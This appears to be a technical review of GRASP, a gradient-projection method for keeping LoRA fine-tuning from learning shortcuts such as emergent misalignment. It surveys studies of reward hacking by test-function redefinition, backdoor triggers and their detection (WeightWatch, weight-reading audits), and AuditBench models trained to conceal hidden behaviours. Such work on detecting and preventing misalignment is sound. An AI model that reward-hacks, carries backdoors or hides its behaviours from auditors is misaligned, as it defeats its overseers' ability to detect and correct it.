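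Li and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on two small language models, RoBERTa-base and GPT-2, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one experiment, they planted a shortcut by adding "!!" to the end of the second sentence in some training examples. A quarter of the examples were eligible. Among these, they added the marks to 90% of the examples where the second sentence followed from the first and 10% of the others. EDGE raised RoBERTa's overall accuracy from 81.2% to 83.5%, and its accuracy in the worst group (the combination of label and marks where the model is least accurate) from 73.5% to 77.4%. GPT-2's worst-group accuracy rose only from 64.2% to 65.0%.

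The gains were also small on six test sets with naturally occurring shortcuts, between 0.2 and 0.8 points for RoBERTa. Gradient alignment, which unlike EDGE needs labels for the bias, did equally well or slightly better on five of the six. EDGE's gain was much larger on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually predicts the class. It raised the worst group's accuracy from 62.2% to 85.5% with a fully fine-tuned ResNet-18 image classifier, compared with 87.5% for gradient alignment.

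EDGE and GRASP need different kinds of data. EDGE needs some examples where the shortcut fails, because those are the examples it gives more weight. In the insecure-code data, every example fits the malicious persona, so reweighting the examples would not obviously help. GRASP's theory fits that case well, but it is less useful when the shortcut appears in only part of the data, because averaging then weakens the common push.

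### Contrast pairs and a vampire

Someone who knows what the unwanted behaviour looks like can find a direction by writing examples with and without it and taking the average difference between the model's activations on them. Nobody has to label the model's own outputs. One researcher with a single graphics card tried this on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, in a coding environment where the model was supposed to solve programming problems but could cheat by redefining the function that ran the tests. Gaining reward through a flaw in the grading is called reward hacking.

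The experiment used the direction for gradient routing rather than projection. Training sent the gradients of suspected cheating to a separate adapter, which the researcher switched off afterwards. Without routing, the final model cheated on 32.3% of the test problems. Routing with a direction made from about 20 pairs of honest and cheating solutions reduced this to zero, as did routing with a direction made from texts about vampires and werewolves. With a random direction, the model still cheated on 9.4% of the problems.

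A flaw in the setup caused this. To speed up learning, the researcher had inserted cheating solutions from elsewhere into the early training batches, while the model wrote the honest ones itself. The direction only had to separate the inserted text from the model's own, and almost any meaningful direction could do that. The random vector was also a poor comparison because, unlike the other directions, it lay outside the subspace that the adapter used.

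The researcher then removed the flaw and measured how well each direction separated cheating solutions from honest ones. The score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged solutions that cheat) and recall (the share of cheating solutions that get flagged), with more weight on precision.

| Where the direction comes from | Vampire versus werewolf | Handwritten pairs | Pairs written by the model | True labels |
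|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Weight gradients | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Inside the adapter (Ax) | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Adapter output (BAx) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

No direction from contrast pairs scored above 0.5, while the best direction fitted to true labels reached 0.69. On the weight gradients, which are most relevant to projection, the handwritten pairs did worse than the vampires, and the model's own pairs did only slightly better.

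A direction that is a poor classifier may still be useful for projection, which removes the same direction from every gradient without having to decide which examples are bad. But if the gradients of honest and cheating solutions are similar along that direction, removing it will hinder both. GRASP's top direction has not been tested for this.

The researcher also used the pairs only to set the starting points of two adapters, one in the direction of cheating and one in the opposite direction, and switched off the first after training. Cheating fell from 52.9% to 19.5%. When the starting points were swapped, the final model cheated 22% of the time and solved slightly fewer problems (15% rather than 17.2%). Most of the reduction evidently did not depend on which adapter started in which direction.

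### Stronger controls than a random direction

The usual control for any such direction is a random one of the same size, but this would barely test GRASP because removing a random direction would hardly affect training. If u and v are random unit vectors for a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix, subtracting the component along uvᵀ removes on average one 25-millionth of the gradient's squared length. Drawing u and v from the 32-dimensional spaces that the adapter uses makes the control fairer, but uvᵀ still holds on average only 1/1,024 of the squared length of the naive update, while GRASP's top direction holds about half. The published tests of GRASP don't include a random direction, but beating one would only show that removing a large part of the update matters.

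Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, propose a better control: a vector built in the same way for a rival target. They made steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. Asking for one framework in the prompt raised its score and lowered the other's. The vectors moved both scores alike in all three models tested, and the Kantian and utilitarian versions often produced the same answer word for word. Each vector mostly represented a general request to apply some ethical framework, and only 5–8% of its squared length was specific to one framework. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built with the same recipe, did shift the models' behaviour in different directions.

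Other experiments also found that placebo directions work in some cases but not in others. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), three comparison vectors had effects of 0.61 to 0.67 on a Qwen model, compared with 0.54 for the intended vector and 0.18 for a random one. In a Llama model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.82 and none of the comparison vectors exceeded 0.09. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.124 for vectors from contrast pairs and almost none for three kinds of control, including vectors from the same examples with shuffled labels. There is no way to know whether placebo directions will work in a given case without trying some.

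The educational dataset could provide a control for GRASP on insecure code. One could fine-tune an adapter on it, take the top singular pair at every site, and project those pairs out while training on the malicious version. If this removed misalignment just as well, the persona would not be the reason for GRASP's success. The top directions of both adapters might instead encode something the datasets share, such as answering only in code. Another useful control would be to remove the malicious adapter's second singular direction, which is also large and comes from the same run.

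A harmless fine-tune is a useful baseline even before any projection, because it can show that a change isn't specific to harmful training. The TopKLoRA paper mentions that researchers had linked the onset of emergent misalignment to a rotation of the output vector in a rank-1 adapter. Later work found the same rotation when training on benign data.

### Checking a direction before removing it

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues advise developers to inspect the top singular vectors and make a "domain-informed judgment" about whether they represent a correlation worth removing. They don't explain how to inspect the vectors, each of which is a list of several thousand numbers, and there are hundreds of them.

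The method that takes the least compute is to compare u₁ with the vector that the model's output layer stores for each word and list the closest words. This works for matrices that write to the residual stream. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested a version of it on a 270-million-parameter Gemma model. Some of the fine-tuned copies had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase sets off. Here, the phrase made generated code send web requests to the wrong address. A language model read a one-page summary of the words most affected by the weight change and judged whether anything was wrong. It caught 40 of 47 backdoors in fully fine-tuned models but none of 48 in LoRA adapters. When it was instead given the words that the adapted model had made more likely on six example tasks, it caught 41 of the 48.

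The zero is partly due to the setup. Bulut's adapters changed only attention matrices, which left half of the summary page empty. The other half, based on top singular vectors, did list the telltale word for seven adapters. A backdoor is also harder to find in the largest direction than a persona, because it affects only prompts with the secret phrase. Still, running the adapted model was far more informative than reading its weights.

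Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *From LoRA to Language* when they tried to reconstruct the instruction document behind an adapter. The best method that used only the weights recovered about 23% of the key instructions. The adapted model recovered 39–44% when it wrote the document with the help of a small trained add-on. But these adapters had learned from the document's text. For adapters trained only on behaviour, as GRASP's are, trained writers recovered 1–2%.

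Their controls show that a plausible description can be misleading. One of the methods that read only weights scored 22.7% with the right adapter and 22.5% with an adapter for a different skill, so its output barely depended on which adapter it was given. The updates for different skills were also very similar, with an average cosine of 0.88 (1 would mean identical directions). When Swadha and colleagues first subtracted the average of all the adapters, 73% of the top words for an adapter appeared in its own document, compared with 40% without the subtraction. A single network generated all the adapters, which probably makes them more alike than separately trained ones. Even so, it would make sense in GRASP too to subtract the average update of a few harmless fine-tunes before reading any words off the top direction.

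A newer option is to generate text that strongly activates the direction. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to do this and tested it on rank-1 adapters with planted triggers. Given the adapter's input vector, 69% of the generated texts named the trigger when it was a theme such as Norway or dogs, but none did when it was a three-digit code. The 69% figure assumes that the correct sign of the vector is known. Pooling both signs, as someone who didn't know the correct one would have to, gives 35%. The method should reveal a persona more easily than a code, but a rank-1 adapter has only one direction to interpret, while the top direction in a rank-32 adapter may mix several things.

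Developers could also ask a model trained to answer questions about adapter weights, such as the one in *LoRAcles*. According to the paper's abstract, the model is prone to hallucinations and reports only the most salient changes.

The most useful check is probably to measure what the direction does, since running the model has worked much better than reading its weights. GRASP's first stage has already produced the naive adapter, so the developer can compare the answers the model gives to unrelated questions with and without it. If nothing undesirable turns up, there may be no reason to remove anything. Otherwise, the developer can subtract σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ from the naive adapter at every site and ask the questions again to see whether the top direction contributes to the problem. Repeating the test on clean examples of the task shows how much removal would reduce task performance before any retraining.

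*Spectral Surgery* contains an approximation that takes less computation. If G is the gradient of the loss on some set of examples, u₁ᵀGv₁ is the rate at which the loss changes as σ₁ grows. A clearly negative value on clean task examples means that the direction still helps with the task and that removing it will probably do harm. The paper uses only the absolute value, averaged over a small calibration set, but this use depends on the sign. The calculation takes one gradient per set of examples and covers all sites at once. However, it applies only to small changes in σ₁, and near the end of training the gradient can be close to zero even for a direction that is important for the task.

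A developer who already suspects a particular trait can run a more specific test with a few labelled texts. In the political experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used 100 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning excerpts to measure how well the top output direction in each layer separated the two groups. They did this only to choose layers for the activation-ablation methods they compared with GRASP, but it could also help a developer decide whether the direction is political. The test should also include a placebo, such as separating questions from statements. If the direction does that just as well as it separates left from right, it is probably not specific to politics.

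## Do the largest directions hold the shortcut or the task?

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues infer that the top direction holds the persona. When they projected it out, the coding model stopped giving misaligned answers but still wrote insecure code almost as often as the naive model. They argue that if the direction had held the task, removing it would have destroyed the task. But GRASP trains a new adapter after choosing the directions, and the new adapter can learn the task along other directions. So the task doesn't need the top direction, but the naive adapter may still have used it. Other experiments test this more directly by monitoring, deleting or rescaling the directions of a finished update without retraining, but their results seem to conflict.

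### Backdoors among the top twenty

People who download a fine-tuned model usually can't see its training data, but they can subtract the base model's weights from it. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses this difference, ΔW, to detect backdoors. Its method, WeightWatch, takes the top 20 output vectors of ΔW for each of the two matrices per layer that write to the residual stream. It runs ordinary conversations through the model and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each vector. It then flags any new input whose activations have a similarity outside the recorded range for any vector.

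The backdoored models complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger such as "BadMagic". Zhong and Raghunathan report that WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of triggered uses across nine setups, with false positives below 1%. Their detailed results include one exception, a LoRA adapter with three alternative triggers, for which WeightWatch flagged 27% of prompts and 67% of completed answers. They attribute the low rates to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in conversations. With rarer words in a new adapter, WeightWatch flagged 53% of prompts but still only 70% of answers, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

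These detection rates provide little evidence about the first direction in particular, because WeightWatch monitors 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model (it skips the last three layers) and only one has to react. In the paper's case study, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it ranked twelfth in its matrix, so GRASP with one direction per site would have left it in place. In two other worked examples, the directions that reacted ranked first, second, third, eleventh and thirteenth.

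Zhong and Raghunathan also showed that the top 20 directions can help cause a new behaviour. Unlearning had made one of their models, Zephyr-RMU, produce nonsense when asked about hazardous biology. Removing the flagged directions from its activations raised its accuracy on such questions from 31.2% to 56.2%, compared with 63.7% before unlearning. Its general knowledge score stayed at about 57%. The recovery required a more sensitive threshold, with 8.5% false positives.

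Their analysis of OLMo 7B, an open model with public training data, gives some support to the idea that surprising content produces large directions. A language model summarised the conversations that activated each direction most strongly. Refusals made up only about 1% of the supervised training data but appeared in the summaries of 16 directions. Marketing text made up 5.8% and appeared in two, while politics made up 3.7% and appeared in none. A pretrained model has seen plenty of marketing text but rarely refuses requests, so refusals should surprise it more. However, the summaries are crude. One direction in a Llama model responded to Chinese political essays, programming help and Japanese lessons.

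In the backdoor and unlearning experiments, WeightWatch detected behaviour that the training was designed to produce. For example, half of the training examples for the fully fine-tuned backdoor models contained a trigger. The results are good evidence that large directions carry what a model has newly learned, but they do not show that a shortcut has larger directions than a task.

### Keeping only the first direction

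Another group of researchers experimented on AuditBench, a collection of 56 LoRA-tuned models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The models had also been trained not to admit what they do. The researchers reduced each update to its top singular direction and asked the resulting models 15 general questions about unusual habits. An investigator model then read the answers and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

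The success rate was 85–98% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It was 18–38% for models that had learned it from example conversations, close to the rate without truncation. The researchers suggest that the first direction holds the behaviour and the smaller ones hold the training to conceal it. That would explain the high success rate, but the rate would also be high if any weakening of the adapter broke the concealment. Scaling the whole adapter down by the same amount would distinguish the two explanations, but the experiment did not include this comparison.

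The gap between the two kinds of model also has a simpler explanation. Before the concealment training, models trained on documents admitted their behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for those trained on conversations. Undoing the concealment could therefore reveal much less in the models trained on conversations.

The researchers also tried a model that had learned to exploit 52 different biases in a reward model (a model that scores answers during training). With one direction per matrix, the investigator identified none of the biases. It identified three biases with either two or three directions, but suspected that reward models were involved only with three directions. This fits the view that the first direction can isolate a behaviour only when there is one main behaviour. In AuditBench, the hidden behaviour is the main thing the training teaches, so it resembles the task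 in GRASP's experiments at least as much as the shortcut.

### Shortcuts in the small directions

Sun and Troitskii tested updates that contain both a task and a shortcut, and found that removing the small directions weakened the shortcut. They fully fine-tuned three chat models on four classification tasks, with three training runs each. The CivilComments task is to judge whether an online comment is toxic, and toxic comments in the data mention certain social groups more often. The other three tasks are to judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether evidence supports a claim (FEVER) and whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP). In these three, a model can get many answers right by checking how many words the two texts share.

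They measured shortcut reliance as the accuracy on examples where the shortcut works minus the accuracy on examples where it fails. After training, they computed the SVD of the update to each matrix, kept the largest directions and deleted the rest, varying the share kept from 90% to 5%. The table shows the largest reduction in shortcut reliance they achieved while losing less than two percentage points of accuracy. The share of directions kept is in brackets.

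| Task | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 68% (20%) | 42% (20%) | 60% (5%) |
| MNLI | 41% (5%) | 23% (10%) | 45% (5%) |
| FEVER | 42% (20%) | 34% (15%) | 44% (10%) |
| QQP | 45% (5%) | 45% (5%) | 38% (5%) |

The gap shrank in all 12 cases. The method needs no labels, but Sun and Troitskii picked the best share to keep by measuring the gap, which requires knowing where the shortcut fails. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut would probably shrink the gap less.

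Their controls suggest that the order matters. When they kept the smallest directions instead and deleted the largest on CivilComments, accuracy collapsed faster than the gap shrank, the opposite of what one would expect from GRASP's assumptions. Keeping a random selection gave results in between. If only the number of remaining directions mattered, the three versions should have performed alike.

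However, what Sun and Troitskii call the top of the update includes many directions. Most matrices in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model have 3,584 singular values, so keeping 5% leaves 180 directions. GRASP's whole adapter has only 16 or 32, and WeightWatch examines 20. The control that deletes the largest directions removes at least about 360 per matrix. Nobody removed only the largest direction, and between 32% and 77% of the gap remained after the truncations in the table, so part of the shortcut could be in that direction even though much of it is in the tail.

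Sun and Troitskii also acknowledge that deleting directions moves the model back towards the base model, which never learned the shortcut from this data. They can't tell how much of the improvement comes from this and how much from removing the right directions. Shrinking the whole update by a constant factor would help separate the two. The random selection is a rough substitute for that test, and it did worse, which suggests that at least some of the improvement depends on which directions are removed.

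### A marker on every negative review

Sun and Troitskii built another dataset, in which a fixed string of text precedes every negative film review and no positive one. The base model could already classify 88% of the reviews correctly, so they expected fine-tuning to teach it only this marker. In the test set, half of the reviews in each class carried the marker. The fine-tuned 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 51% on this test set, with a gap of 83 points.

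As Sun and Troitskii deleted more directions, accuracy rose and the gap fell. With 5% of the directions left, accuracy was 87% and the gap was about 4 points. They conclude that the whole update encoded the shortcut, so truncation could help only by returning the model to its original state. On CivilComments, by contrast, accuracy stayed nearly constant while the gap shrank.

The intermediate results provide more evidence about GRASP's assumption. With 20% of the directions left, the marker gap had fallen by only about 24%, compared with 68% for the same model on CivilComments. This suggests that a perfectly reliable shortcut lies in higher-ranked directions than a partial one. The comparison is imperfect, because a model that nearly always follows the marker can lose much of its response to the marker before its answers change.

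But the gap almost disappeared when only 5% of the directions remained, about 45 in most of this model's matrices. If the first direction had held most of the response to the marker, the truncated model should still have followed it. So full fine-tuning seems to have spread the shortcut over many directions, even with a perfect shortcut and little else to learn. The spectra are consistent with this, since covering 90% of their energy takes 73–78% of the directions. The curves look nearly the same for all five datasets, so a developer could not have used them to tell which dataset contained the marker.

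### Large directions and useful directions

*Spectral Surgery* concludes that a few directions in a LoRA adapter produce most of its improvement on the task, while many others are neutral or harmful. It trained rank-16 adapters for two 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics, code, instruction following and commonsense questions. It then enlarged or shrank their singular values according to its gradient scores from 128 calibration examples, leaving the directions unchanged.

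The best editing rule beat the unedited adapter in seven of eight combinations of model and task. The largest gain was on commonsense questions, where a Llama model's accuracy rose from 74.0% to 78.4%. Such gains are possible only if some directions were the wrong size for the task before editing.

The evidence that the scores identify the right directions is weaker. One rule enlarges the directions with the highest scores and shrinks those with the lowest, and a control applies the same factors to randomly chosen directions. The scored version did better than the control in two of the eight combinations, equally well in two and worse in four. The control also beat the unedited adapter in five combinations. A rule that used the sign of the gradient produced the large Llama gain, but it reduced a Qwen model's score on strict instruction following from 59.0% to 17.3%.

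This does not contradict either side, because *Spectral Surgery* ranks directions by their effect on the loss and does not test whether the largest ones have the largest effect. But it does make size a risky measure of usefulness, since a large direction may do little for the task and a small one may be essential to it.

### Can both views be right?

These findings may be compatible if the largest directions hold whatever the training examples most consistently share, and LoRA forces this into very few directions. A persona present in every example would then appear in the largest directions of a LoRA adapter, while a correlation that holds for only some examples would appear in the smaller directions of a fully fine-tuned classifier. No published experiment has directly tested this hypothesis.

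The averaging argument behind GRASP gives some reason to think the largest directions don't hold the shortcut. Suppose a shortcut pushes the weights by 2 when it predicts the right label and by −2 when it doesn't. If it is right in 60% of the examples, the average push is only 0.4, compared with 2 for a persona present in every example. Word overlap in MNLI is more like this shortcut than the persona, because some examples with high overlap have the opposite label and teach the model not to rely on it.

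The political data fit less well. Only 70% of the documents lean right, yet the first direction is even more dominant than in the medical adapter, where every example contains bad advice. The other 30% are neutral rather than left-leaning, so they weaken the push to the right without reversing it. By the same arithmetic, the average would be 1.4. That explains why the slant could still be large, but not why the spectral gap is larger than for bad medical advice. Perhaps the first direction also contains the casual style of Reddit posts, which the neutral documents share.

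The evidence that LoRA lacks the tail effect is also weaker than it may seem. Sun and Troitskii trained LoRA adapters of rank 16 to 256 on CivilComments and found that none combined the accuracy of full fine-tuning with a smaller gap. They conclude that LoRA puts the task and the shortcut in the same directions. But they compared whole adapters with truncated full updates, and did not report deleting an adapter's small directions. Their result shows that limiting the rank during training does not remove the shortcut, but it remains unknown which of the adapter's directions hold it.

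Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compare the two training methods more directly by training Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with rank-32 LoRA and with full fine-tuning. Over four training runs of the chat version, 3.4% of answers were misaligned after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. They also measured how much of the weight update writes along a misalignment direction, defined as the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. With LoRA, this was 3.7 times the amount expected by chance for insecure code and 1.7 times for secure code. With full fine-tuning, it was about 1.4 times for both.

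So the training method can change both what a model learns from the same data and how the update stores it. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only the largest directions of the full update, misalignment rose slightly, but it rose just as much in the model trained on secure code, so those directions evidently did not contain a strong hidden persona.

Their LoRA result is less favourable to GRASP than it looks at first. The residual stream of this model has 5,120 dimensions, so 3.7 times chance is 3.7/5,120, or about 0.07% of the update's squared size. If θ is the angle between the top output direction u₁ and the misalignment direction, then u₁ alone contributes cos²θ times its share of the squared size. In a rank-32 adapter, that share is at least 1/32. Therefore

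cos²θ ≤ 32 × 0.0007 ≈ 0.023

This puts θ at 81 degrees or more. If u₁ holds half of the squared size, as in GRASP's medical adapter, the angle is about 88 degrees. The largest direction in these adapters is therefore generally almost perpendicular to the direction that separates misaligned from aligned answers. These angles are averages over the matrices that write to the residual stream in layers 49 to 53, so u₁ could be closer to the misalignment direction at a few sites.

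This does not refute GRASP, whose experiments used the coding version of the model and a learning rate five times as high. The top direction could also cause misalignment indirectly, by writing something that later layers turn into the persona. The misalignment direction is also not unique, since Drake and Eberstadt built a second one without using any misaligned fine-tune, and it overlapped only modestly with the first. Contrary to their prediction, the LoRA updates were not concentrated along the second direction either. Still, the calculation makes it hard to argue that u₁ is the same as the persona direction that other researchers find in activations.

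A lower rank may also favour the trait. In single runs with the same learning rate, Drake and Eberstadt found that misalignment fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, while the model wrote insecure code somewhat more often. They suggest that a small adapter reuses an existing persona because it has too little room for a separate solution. But the higher-rank adapters also reached a lower training loss, and models with 7 and 14 billion parameters did not show the same pattern. Full fine-tuning does not reliably prevent misalignment. In one comparison, 22% of answers were misaligned after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, compared with 25% after LoRA.

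### A test of the explanation

To test the hypothesis, an experimenter would have to vary the training method and the consistency of the shortcut separately. For example, they could teach a model to solve problems in an invented arithmetic notation, using datasets in which 100%, 80% or 60% of the explanations are in Spanish and the rest are in English. They would train the model on each dataset separately with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. Accuracy on new problems would measure how well the model learned the task, and the share of Spanish answers to unrelated English questions would measure how strongly it learned the shortcut.

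The experimenter would then edit each finished update without further training, dividing it into a top part and a bottom part that each hold about half of its squared size. The top part might be a single direction in an adapter and several hundred in a full update. Deleting only the first direction from both would be an unfair comparison, because it might remove half of the squared size from an adapter and very little from a full update. One version of each model would lose the top part and another would lose the bottom part. A third would keep all directions but multiply the whole update by 0.71, which also halves its squared size.

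If the consistency of the data determines which directions are largest, deleting those directions should remove most of the Spanish when every explanation is Spanish, and less when only 60% are, with either training method. If the training method matters more, the Spanish should be concentrated in the largest directions at every percentage with LoRA, and spread out with full fine-tuning. GRASP's assumption would be doubtful if deleting an adapter's largest directions damaged the arithmetic as much as it reduced the Spanish, even when every explanation was Spanish.

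## How does projection change a training step?

GRASP's third stage restarts the adapter and trains it again, using the saved vectors u and v for each LoRA site. Training differs from an ordinary run at only one point, between computing the gradient and updating the weights. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix W at a site, the training program replaces it with

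G′ = G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ

and passes G′ to the optimiser. The number uᵀGv measures how much of the gradient lies along uvᵀ, and the subtraction takes out exactly that much.

### The closest permitted update

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues use projection to keep the number uᵀWv fixed during fine-tuning at its pretrained value, uᵀW₀v, which need not be zero. This number measures how strongly the matrix W turns an input along v into an output along u.

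If a training step changes W by D, then uᵀWv changes by uᵀDv, so the step has to satisfy uᵀDv = 0. Many updates do. The natural choice is the one closest to what ordinary training would have done, which (leaving aside the sign and the learning rate) means minimising ½‖D − G‖_F² under that condition. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the condition, setting the derivative to zero gives

D − G + λuvᵀ = 0, so D = G − λuvᵀ

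Multiplying D by uᵀ on the left and v on the right gives uᵀDv = uᵀGv − λ, because u and v have length one. This must be zero, so λ = uᵀGv and D is the G′ above. Each site has its own matrix, so the program can treat all the sites separately.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues present the constraint as a first-order approximation. It would hold exactly if W itself were trained by plain gradient descent, because uᵀWv is linear in W. The adapter and the optimiser make it approximate.

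Including the extra training run, the insecure-code experiment used about two and a half times the compute of ordinary fine-tuning, with two naive epochs followed by three with projection. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues say that projection adds one inner product per site to each step, of order d_out + d_in (the numbers of outputs and inputs of the matrix), and call this extra work negligible.

That is right only if the program avoids computing G. The published algorithm computes the gradient of W "as usual", but LoRA normally doesn't compute it at all, since W₀ is frozen. Ouyang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Low-Rank Parameterization*, describe a LoRA variant that does need G. It rebuilds G from each layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs, which takes an additional matrix multiplication per site and raised memory use on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 20.4 to 21.6 GB.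 GRASP can get by with less. G is a sum of terms δxᵀ over the tokens in the batch, so

uᵀGv = Σ (u·δ)(v·x)

For a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix, the projection takes about 10,000 multiplications per token, compared with 25 million to pass the token through the matrix once.

### Three projections of the same gradient

GRASP removes very little of the gradient. For example, suppose W has two inputs and two outputs, and u and v are both (1, 0), so u represents the first output and v the first input. Each row of the gradient corresponds to an output and each column to an input.

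| Projection | Formula | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | G | 4, 1 | 2, 3 |
| Rank-1 (GRASP) | G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ | 0, 1 | 2, 3 |
| Output side | (I − uuᵀ)G | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |
| Both sides | (I − uuᵀ)G(I − vvᵀ) | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

GRASP's projection only blocks the link from the first input to the first output. Training can still link the second input to the first output (the 1 in the first row) and the first input to the second output (the 2 in the second row). The output-side projection prevents the matrix from learning anything new that writes along u. Projecting both sides leaves only the 3, so the learned update doesn't depend on the input along v or write along u.

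Suppose v is a feature that programming prompts share and u pushes the model towards the malicious persona. GRASP's projection blocks that one association, but training can still attach the same push to another feature that most prompts contain. Projecting the output side would prevent this at that site, but it would also stop training from using u for legitimate purposes. Projecting both sides would also stop the matrix from learning new responses to v, which the task may well need. In a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix, the three projections remove 1, 5,000 and 9,999 of the gradient's 25 million dimensions.

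*Towards Continual Learning* (Chavan, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided form for a different purpose, as does OPLoRA, another method for limiting forgetting. Its method, Subspace Tuning, protects the largest singular directions of the pretrained matrix rather than those of an update. It is meant to keep the matrix's response to protected inputs exactly the same and add nothing new along protected outputs. Keeping any of the other three blocks of the gradient would break this. GRASP is meant only to keep one number per site at its pretrained value. If the first row of W₀ is (5, 2), a GRASP step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes it to (5, 1.9). Ablating u from the activations would instead delete the first output, including the 5 that the model learned in pretraining.

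All three projections would have the same effect on the naive update. If u and v are its top singular pair, then uᵀΔW = σ₁vᵀ, so the naive adapter's output along u depends only on the input's component along v. The projections differ only in how they treat the gradients of the second run. The naive update therefore does not show which other inputs might come to drive u once training can no longer use v.

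### Testing Theorem 2

In Theorem 2, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues state that, under the assumptions of Theorem 1, the projection removes nearly all of the shortcut part of each gradient in the second run and little of the task part. The share removed is 1 minus terms of order ‖μ_T‖_F/(ᾱ_S√r_T) and 1/√N for the shortcut part, and at most of order 1/√r_T for the average task gradient.

The task half follows from the bound of ‖μ_T‖_F/√r_T on the task's largest direction, because the projection can't remove more than that. For a task with 16 equal directions, the projection removes at most a quarter of the average task gradient's length. The part that varies randomly between examples loses almost nothing if it is spread evenly over all 25 million dimensions, as the proof assumes.

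For the shortcut half, let m be the product of the alignments, (u·u_S)(v·v_S), which Theorem 1 bounds from below. The shortcut part of a gradient is αu_Sv_Sᵀ, and its component along uvᵀ is αm. The proof concludes that the remainder has a size of about α(1 − m). But the remainder is the matrix α(u_Sv_Sᵀ − m·uvᵀ), and because the removed and remaining parts are at right angles, its size is

α√(1 − m²)

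The remaining fraction of the length, √(1 − m²), is much larger than 1 − m when m is close to 1. If m is 0.8, the projection removes a component with 80% of the original length and leaves one with 60%. If m is 0.99, it leaves 14%. The remainder drops below 10% only when m exceeds 0.995.

In the earlier example, the shortcut had a strength of 5 and the task had 16 directions of size 0.5. The sharper bound in Theorem 3 allowed an error with a sine of 0.11 on each side. In the worst case, the projection then leaves 16% of the shortcut gradient, or about 0.78. Most of this is in two rank-1 pieces of about 0.55 each. One writes along u in response to an input at right angles to v, and the other reads v and writes at right angles to u. So the projection would shrink the shortcut from ten times the size of a task direction to two pieces that are each about the size of one. But the remainder still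 points the same way in every example, so it adds up over training just as the original did. It may also persist for longer. In a naive run, the shortcut's gradient shrinks once the model has learned the persona, whereas a model that can't learn it along uvᵀ continues to predict it poorly.

The errors could be larger than this, given the measured spectra. The next table shows how much of the shortcut gradient each projection could leave at three kinds of site. It assumes that the angular error on both sides equals the best bound the theory could guarantee, given the spectral gap at each kind of site.

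| Site | Angle | Rank-1 | Output side | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ratio, medical | 26° | 59% | 43% | 19% |
| Average ratio, political | 21° | 49% | 36% | 13% |
| Clearest gap, medical | 8° | 20% | 14% | 2% |

Near-complete removal isn't guaranteed at the gaps Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measured, but the actual angles could be much smaller, so GRASP doesn't necessarily leave half of the shortcut in place. The rank-1 projection is also the most sensitive to errors, because it needs both vectors to be right. If u were perfect but v·v_S were only 0.5, it would leave 87% of the shortcut gradient, while the output-side projection would remove all of it. This case matters because there are better theoretical grounds for trusting u than v.

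The guarantee for the task is similarly loose. If the smaller singular directions of the measured updates represent the task, its average gradient is about as spread out as one with two to five equal singular directions. If uvᵀ then coincided with the task's largest direction, the projection could remove a component up to 45–71% as long as that gradient.

### Gradients for A and B

The derivation so far assumes that training changes W. LoRA trains A and B, and the step from one to the other can undo part of the projection. By the chain rule, a program that uses G′ in place of G gives A the gradient cBᵀG′ and B the gradient cG′Aᵀ, where c is LoRA's scaling factor. If plain gradient descent then updates both matrices, W changes by

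−ηc²(G′AᵀA + BBᵀG′)

plus a much smaller term in η². Oh, Baik and Lee (2026), in *SDS-LoRA*, and Ouyang and colleagues both derive this expression for an ordinary gradient G. *LoRA-Pro* (2024) describes LoRA training in the same terms, as full fine-tuning with a substitute gradient of rank at most 2r.

The projection guarantees that uᵀG′v is zero. What matters now, however, is

uᵀG′AᵀAv + uᵀBBᵀG′v

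and this is generally not zero. AᵀA turns v into a different vector, and G′ may still contain a link from that vector to u. Both terms are certain to vanish only if AᵀAv is a multiple of v and BBᵀu is a multiple of u. Oh and colleagues find that the singular values of A and B are highly uneven in practice, so AᵀA generally pulls v towards whichever input directions A already favours.

In the 2×2 example, suppose a new rank-1 adapter has A = (1, 1), B = 0 and c = 1. Before the first step, the second term is zero and AᵀAv is (1, 1). The first row of G′ is (0, 1), so uᵀG′AᵀAv = 1. Without projection, the first row would be (4, 1) and the result 5. Projection therefore reduces the change in uᵀWv from 5η to η, but not to zero. For a larger adapter, if A is random and the rest of the gradient's output along u is as large as the part removed, projection typically leaves about 1/√r of the original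 change, which is a quarter at rank 16.

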